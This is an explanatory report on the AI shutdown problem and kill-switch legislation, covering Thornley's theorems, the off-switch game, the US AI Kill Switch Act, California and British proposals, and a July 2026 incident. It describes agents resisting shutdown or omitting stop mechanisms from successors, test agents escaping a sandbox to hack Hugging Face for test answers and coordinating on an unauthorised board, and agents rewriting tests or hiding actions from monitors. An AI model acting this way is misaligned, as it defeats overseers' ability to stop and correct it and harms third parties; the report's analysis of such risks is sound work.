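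The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one. Thornley assumes that the agent:

- ranks any two options in the same way whatever else is available;
- has consistent rankings, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C;
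- thinks at least one step ahead;
- prefers a higher chance of a better outcome;
- does not care about shifts in probability between outcomes that it ranks equally;
- does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare. It adds the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values both exactly equally. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

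The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes tamper with a button even though tampering takes time and effort. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 in the next step. Suppose also that it does not care whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Developers can't easily avoid this by building impatient agents, because useful work often requires an agent to give something up now for a later benefit.

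Developers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering, which would violate the last assumption of the First Theorem. Thornley thinks this can be only part of a solution. Developers can penalise every kind of tampering they think of, but the agent may learn to avoid only those kinds. The dislike may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward. Perez reports that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon reached a stricter conclusion in December 2025. They argue that the loss in value from evading shutdown should be "infinitely larger" than anything the agent could gain from its task. If the penalty were finite, a large enough gain would make evasion worthwhile.

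Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about the danger should change its plans. This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it again depends on an agent that cares about what people want. Thornley aims to find protection that still works if training has failed to produce such an agent. A legal duty would have to cover badly trained systems too, so Thornley's starting point is the safer one for legislators.

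### An agent that ignores how long it will run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up complete preferences by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent picks at random between a short run and a long one, however good or bad either is.

Choosing at random whether to obey a shutdown command would be dangerous. Thornley answers that an agent almost never faces a real choice between being shut down at one certain time and at another. Whatever a competent agent does, it must allow for some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. He illustrates this with an agent that wants only to make paperclips and can allow shutdown or resist it.

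| Choice | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long, so the agent allows it. Thornley calls this neutrality, which means that the agent never sacrifices anything to change how long it is likely to run.

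He derives neutrality from the assumption that a competent agent with no preference between outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability between them. A customer who is happy with any flavour of ice cream, for instance, won't bribe the seller to rig a random draw. The guarantee that a neutral agent never resists shutdown also requires that, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. If resisting had no downside, or helped with the task, the proof would not rule it out.

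Thornley would train this behaviour by lowering an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that collect coins in a simple grid, and that the agents learned to be nearly neutral between run lengths and to collect coins nearly as well as possible for a given length.

Thorstad objects that judging performance separately for each game length hides a loss. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. A neutral agent extends the game only some of the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins, so the loss has no upper limit. But some of that loss comes from letting people decide how long a system runs, which is what a stop mechanism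 is for. An operator who wants the longer run could in principle order it.

This approach sacrifices less usefulness than designing an agent to seek shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which every outcome is bad for the agent except shutdown. The agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of working.

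### Would an agent pass the property on?

Omohundro argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification, because a changed goal would lead to worse results by the standards of the current one. An agent that accepts shutdown because of its goals would therefore have a reason to give its successors the same goals, which gives some grounds for optimism that they would accept shutdown too. But if the acceptance is a separate rule that interferes with the agent's goals, then by the same argument it has a reason to drop the rule.

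The off-switch game shows how a self-improving system with the right aim could have reason to keep its stop mechanism working. Suppose an agent designs a successor that will face the gamble from the worked example, worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The successor's decision is worth 9 − 11e with an off switch, where e is the human error rate, and 7 without one. If the switch also slows work, and that reduces the value by c, the agent should include the switch as long as c is less than 2 − 11e. With an error rate of 5%, c must be below 1.45.

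Suppose that the successor has learned more about what people want and is 99% confident that an action of this kind is good, while people still err 5% of the time. By its own calculation, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it would leave the switch out of the next model. If its confidence is justified, people gain slightly on average. If the true probability is still 90%, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting 8.45, and people have lost the switch that would have protected them. People may also make more errors when judging the proposals of a more capable system, just as its growing confidence lowers the highest error rate at which it would keep the switch.

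Safe interruptibility comes from the learning method, so a successor that learns differently may lack it. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason of its own to give a successor a stop button. Similarly, Thornley's neutral agent will not sacrifice anything either to avoid shutdown or to make shutdown more likely, for instance by repairing a broken button. If a successor would work slightly faster without a stop mechanism, neutrality gives the agent no reason to accept the slower design. Thornley deliberately limits his proposal to shutdown and leaves out the wider demands of corrigibility, including that an agent stay correctable as it modifies itself and creates new agents.

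Thornley considers whether an agent would rewrite its own incomplete preferences. Such an agent can make a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for nothing, and it might complete its preferences to prevent this. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead an agent to choose plans that are strictly worse than others available to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this with theorems. Thornley argues that an agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. If developers can train it to do that, it has no need to change its preferences for this reason.

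*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) deals with successors more directly. It builds on *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a version of the off-switch game in which the players may not see everything that matters. The 2025 paper's single-round theorem leaves out successors because an agent that makes only one decision has no time to build any. The paper covers corrigible successors only in settings with many steps or no fixed end.

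Even an agent that intended to pass the property on might fail. Thornley argues that human developers may not get the behaviour they want because they may reward the wrong thing, the model may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet reliably check what it has learned. An AI system that trains its successor faces the same problems, and may do the work faster than people can review it. Developers could require a person to test each new model's stop mechanism before the model runs or trains another. Legislators could also cap recursive self-improvement, as a Californian proposal would.

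### Cooperation and control of the hardware

These results all concern systems that can interfere with their own shutdown. Thornley contrasts such systems with MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent them, so whether it stops depends only, or almost only, on what people want.

People who control the hardware can be in the same position with a more capable system, because they can cut the power or let a chip licence expire. Engineers can test either method without knowing what the model has learned. They do not need to show that the model is uncertain about its aims, that it learned by a suitable method or that it is neutral about how long it runs. It also does not matter whether a successor on the same machines inherited these properties.

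This independence holds only if the system cannot reach the power controls or the keys that sign licences, and a system that manages the data centre's software can reach them. Someone must also decide to use the controls or keys, and a system that hides what it is doing can delay that decision without touching the hardware. People can stop a system running on machines that nobody has identified only if it cooperates.

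## What would the AI Kill Switch Act require?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to cut off their most powerful AI systems, regardless of what those systems would choose. It would not regulate what a model has learned. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' 15-page *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and issue any emergency orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks and essential services.

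### Which companies and systems would it cover?

A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing in the United States. A "covered entity" operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts organisations that operate or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

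The table applies these tests to some invented cases.

| Organisation | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that sold $2 billion of access last year to a model that took $150 million of computing to build | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| A software company that earned $600 million last year from a customer-service product built on that model | Probably | It operates a system that incorporates the model and offers it to others |
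| The furniture retailer whose purchasing agent calls the model | No | It does not offer the technology to anyone else |
| A laboratory that sells nothing and uses a $300 million model for its own research | No | No third party has access |
| A start-up that began selling an equally costly model in January | Not before next January | It had no revenue from the model last year |
| A university that offers such a model only to academics | No | The academic exemption applies |

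The start-up's case also matters for established developers, because they replace their models often. The wording could mean that the $500 million has to come from one particular model, or that revenue from all the company's covered systems counts. Under the first reading, a developer could sell a new model for up to a year before the duty applied, and might have replaced it by then. Under the second, sales of older models would make the duty apply to the new one at once.

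The Secretary could settle the question by rule. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each update must take into account the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI capabilities in national security, and the way companies release their weights. Lieu told CNBC that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

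### What would a company have to be able to do?

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The list clearly includes ending inference and revoking a user's access, which are two of the seven layers at which people can stop an AI system. It does not mention the credentials that agents hold with other companies, so a developer could comply fully while a customer's agent kept its access to e-mail and supplier accounts. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it is hard to tell what that item adds to stopping inference everywhere.

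Throttling is missing from the list, although Congressman Ted Lieu's press release names it first among the abilities that companies would have to keep. The bill instead includes throttling among the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule. The others are disabling or restricting one of the system's capabilities, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these would help a hospital or a power company that relies on a model. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But after considering all this, the Secretary could still require only the four basic capabilities and comply with the bill.

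The bill also leaves out training, and Lieu's account suggests that he did this on purpose. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC, comparing the bill to crash tests for cars. If a developer's current model were training its own successor, the developer would therefore need to be able to stop the current model from answering, but not to stop the training run. The Secretary must consider throttling a system's computing power. Read broadly, that measure might cover a training run, but it would be a weak basis for controlling recursive self-improvement.

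The text also does not require a company to test its stop mechanism. CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards, but these are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rule.

### What would count as an incident?

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it, and the government would keep any non-public details it received confidential. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

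- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

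The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without authorisation.

Only the second kind requires any harm. An agent that hid a file from its monitor would qualify even if it caused no harm. Read literally, the fourth kind could include a coding agent that, when asked to fix a program, instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. Companies might have to send CISA many such reports, or they might interpret "goal" narrowly and send very few.

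An emergency order, however, requires a finding that an incident "has occurred", and the discovery of a dangerous ability is not an incident. If CISA learned that a model already on sale could help an amateur make a nerve agent, but nobody had yet used it that way and the model had neither hidden the ability nor pursued a goal of its own, the Secretary would have no clear ground for an order. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill in Lieu's press release for letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does mention credible risk, but in the graduated framework that the Secretary must consider for the companies' own capabilities, not as a ground for an emergency order.

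All four definitions exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment. Without an exemption, a laboratory that caught its model hiding an ability during a test would have to report it as an incident and could face a shutdown order, which would discourage laboratories from running the tests that find such problems.

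### How would an emergency order work?

An emergency order under the bill is a stop order, a legally binding instruction from a public authority to slow, suspend or shut down a system. It would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement.
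2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This may be any of the four required capabilities.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry, which is the data that a running system sends back about its own operation. It also tells operators and users about the order where it can, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
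4. CISA checks the confirmation by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary reports to Congress on the incident, the reasons for the order and each action ordered.
5. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may petition the Secretary to reconsider. The order remains in force in the meantime.
6. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary makes no decision, the petition fails.
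7. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it.

A company that petitioned at the end of the 48 hours might not get an answer until the seventh day, and its service would be switched off throughout. The text doesn't require the company to wait for that answer before going to court, but it also doesn't provide for a court petition to suspend the order.

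The bill sets no standard of evidence for the Secretary's finding and no deadline for reaching it. It also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so a company that had fixed the fault would still need the Secretary to withdraw the order or the court to overturn it.

For most violations, such as failing to maintain the required capabilities or to report an incident, the Secretary could impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions is $20 million a day. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying an order could cost it nearly 15 times what it would lose by complying. But a company whose system earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by shutting down than it would pay in penalties. The government would then have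 to rely on the courts, where the Attorney General could sue for "appropriate relief" at the Secretary's request.

Another clause could weaken the penalties. The bill does not count a failure to comply as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but the clause applies to the whole section and makes no exception for emergencies. A company whose stop mechanism failed when the Secretary ordered a shutdown could argue that it had 30 days to repair the mechanism without penalty.

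### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced their usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, an internal server that supplies software, and used it to get out. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to the test, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally and comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol.

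METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. The full extent may be greater. OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

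Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and used its own AI tools to analyse it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI was slower to understand what had happened. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI found out its own agents were the attackers when, after an internal investigation, it asked for its Hugging Face credentials to be cancelled and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI had also missed warning signs for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan to prevent a repeat through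 better containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

Lieu's press release presents the bill as an answer to this breach, but the sponsors drafted it before the breach was disclosed. The posted draft is stamped July 13, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI did so on July 21. This timing may explain why the text fits the event poorly. If the bill had been law, OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company because of the models it sells, but it could have argued that the breach was not a covered incident.

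OpenAI had not released the research model that drove most of the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude that model. A regulator could reply that the third-party condition helps define a covered company, while a covered technology is defined only by the cost of computing. On that reading, a company that qualifies because of one product must be able to stop every system that exceeds $100 million in computing costs, released or not. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the bill could still apply to part of the event even if it excluded the research model.

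The testing exemption is a larger obstacle. The Secretary could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could answer that the agents were still trying to pass its test. A court would have to decide whether the exemption still applies when agents leave the test environment during a test. If it did not apply, the breach would probably count as loss of control, since OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

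By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to a CNBC report that Lieu's office reposted. Lieu cited unauthorised hacks of this kind as a reason to pass the bill within the year, but the bill's exemption might cover all of them. Congress could fix this with a short amendment ending the exemption once a system's actions reach computers outside the test.

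Even an amended bill would not have stopped this attack, because Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion by the time OpenAI disclosed its models' role. The reporting duty would not have helped much either. OpenAI told the public on July 21. If it became aware of the incident that day, the bill would have given it until August 5 to send CISA a report, and it presented a detailed timeline at a security conference on that date anyway. OpenAI did not detect the incident soon enough, and the bill does not require companies to monitor their systems.

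According to the press release, the bill also addresses the government's restriction of two Anthropic models in June. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A weakness found by researchers does not clearly fall under any of the four kinds of incident, so the Secretary might have had no power to issue an order. Requiring Anthropic to be able to suspend particular users would not have helped it sort them by nationality either.

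### Supporters and critics

The bill's declared supporters are mostly groups that campaign for AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues in Lieu's press release that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects developers who can stop their agents to release products faster and win customers in markets where mistakes are costly. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll measures support for the principle but gives little guidance on the bill's thresholds and exemptions.

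TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, backs such a law in principle but calls detection "the real bottleneck" in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. The Hugging Face breach supports that view. He adds that an agent may have established itself on another company's network before anyone shuts it down, a problem the bill's list of capabilities doesn't address. The bill gives the shutdown decision to the Secretary, contrary to Marlin's complaint that nobody has defined who would decide, but he is right that it doesn't specify how fast the Secretary must act. Its protections against a false alarm that takes down something critical are also thin: a duty to consider the risk when writing the rules, a requirement that orders be proportionate, and an appeal after the fact.

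Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismisses the debate as premature. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that stops people from shutting them down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The July breach partly contradicts him, since the agents did enter another company's computers without permission. But it also showed the importance of monitoring, and accounts of the breach do not suggest that OpenAI tried and failed to shut the agents down.

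### The FRONTIER Act

On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced a competing one, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). It grew out of a 269-page draft that the two had released in June and then split into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

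The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The main duties that the sponsors list include neither a stop mechanism nor a power to order a stop.

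The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because this threshold depends on training rather than sales, the act could cover a laboratory that has not yet sold anything. Independent reviewers might also have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed before July. The act would so cover some of what H.R. 9917 leaves out, and Congress could pass both.

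The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is how far it should restrict state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have limited this restriction to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter laws, but she has not released the full text. Lieu also wants a federal minimum and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

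### Could it pass?

By December 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking website, listed 12 cosponsors in October, two of them Republicans, and no votes. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Lieu hoped to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. But on December 4, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which AI proposals could become law.

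Lieu will have more influence in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and on November 18 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House. The idea of a kill switch also has some Republican support. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said on October 8 that developers need one so that "if it goes rogue, you can stop it", MeriTalk reports. But Guthrie's committee has the FRONTIER Act, not Lieu's bill. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In late November he was still trying to pass his AI legislation before Republican control of the House ended, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

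The Senate blocked a similar proposal in September, Giella reports. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down.

The White House prefers voluntary measures. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before release and ruled out using it for mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies and encouraged the industry to police itself. But his administration's export controls on Anthropic show that it will restrict a model when it sees a danger. Those controls worried other governments that depend on American AI. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio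 asked US diplomats to rebut talk of an American "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A law with that name would make the diplomats' task harder.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), mandatory kill switches have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. Before the election, Trump said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

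## What have California, Britain and the European Union required or rejected?

California's legislature voted to require stop mechanisms in August 2024, almost two years before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill, but he now supports much of what it contained. The British government rejected an emergency power to shut down AI systems, then proposed other powers that could have some of the same effects. The European Union has passed a law that requires a stop button for some AI systems, but the requirement does not take effect until December 2027.

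### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the Californian bill, SB 1047. It mainly covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the final text, this meant ending the model's training and ending the operation of the model and its derivatives where the developer controlled them. Derivatives included versions adjusted for particular customers. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

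An early draft had defined a full shutdown more broadly, to include all copies and derivatives on computers in a person's possession. Some readers took this to include copies that strangers had downloaded, which no developer can switch off. Critics feared that the bill would "squash the open-source AI community", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, and amendments in 2024 limited the definition to what the developer controls. Companies could have met the amended duty, but it would not have required them to be able to stop copies in the hardest cases, where a thief had stolen the weights or a model had copied itself to someone else's machines.

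SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out computing power. If a customer used enough of it to train a covered model, the company would have needed the ability to shut down the machines the customer was using. Both the developer and the rental company could therefore have stopped a training run on rented machines. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, does not cover training.

From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to show the full audit report to the state's attorney general on request, according to the California Legislature's summary.

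### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public. In his veto message, he objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could give people a false sense of security, because a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. The bill also applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that the bill might hold back "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

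None of these objections was specific to the shutdown clause. The point about small models is a good reason not to rely on size alone, but it does not show that a stop mechanism is unnecessary for the largest models. Newsom himself wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom set up a group of experts to propose alternatives. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of the bill. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) quoted her welcoming continued work with the state. The group's report, published in June 2025, called for targeted regulation but, according to TIME, left out the bill's kill-switch requirement.

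### What SB 53 requires instead

In September 2025 Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires companies to disclose their safety practices but not to build a stop mechanism. Developers of large models must publish frameworks that explain how they assess catastrophic risks and manage safety incidents, and they must report critical incidents to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year.

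SB 53 requires companies to report only serious incidents, which Jefferson Public Radio describes as those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, and no one has estimated its cost at close to $1 billion. A company could therefore argue that the law did not require it to report such a breach or to show that it could have stopped the agents.

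### California's plan of November 2026

Newsom changed his position in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations' computers. He issued an executive order that gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. Among other things, he asked them how California could require a kill switch and extend incident reporting to cases of lost control.

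The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated that day, and Newsom released it two days later. The California Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

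Under the plan, companies would have to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, and these protocols would have to be verified, according to the governor's summary as reported by Random Lengths News. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, describes this as a duty to "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies". Without a demonstration, a company could discover only in an emergency that its mechanism doesn't work.

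The state could also issue stop orders, but only if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

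Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this test would let officials act when a system is found to have a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a nerve agent, even if no one has used it yet. The least-restrictive rule would then favour disabling that ability or cutting off suspicious accounts over closing the whole service. But the rule is less useful when the developer's controls are imprecise, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models from all its customers in June 2026 showed.

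Press accounts differ on when officials could use the power. CalMatters reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, while UA.News mentions only evidence of danger. If a refusal is necessary, officials must first contact the company and wait for an answer. This protects companies that are already dealing with a problem, but it takes time, and a company may not know that the system is its own, as OpenAI at first did not when its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. A bill could let officials skip the request when a delay would be dangerous.

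Under the plan, independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement. The governor's summary uses this term only for work without human input, while CalMatters describes the proposed limits more broadly, as covering "the use of AI to design AI". The broader wording could include an engineer who asks a chatbot to correct a line of training code, so legislators would have to decide how much human involvement exempts a project from the cap. They would also need a way to measure what is capped. The plan would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that amount.

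California would also need to find out about dangers in time. The plan would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Licensed private auditors would test models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Newsom has already signed laws setting up a framework for such auditors, but companies do not have to use them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. That pressure can make their evidence for a shutdown less reliable, so the plan suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies.

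The report has no legal force unless the legislature acts, and California has no power of this kind today. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026. Newsom is about to leave office, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Speaking for Anthropic, its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation. He had helped lead the 2025 expert group. Congress could still limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would block states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reporting. California could still create a power to stop models, but it would have less information about when to use it.

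### The British amendment

In May 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding emergency shutdown powers to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Eleven MPs supported him, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, also supported him. The Commons debated his clause with many others on June 16, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

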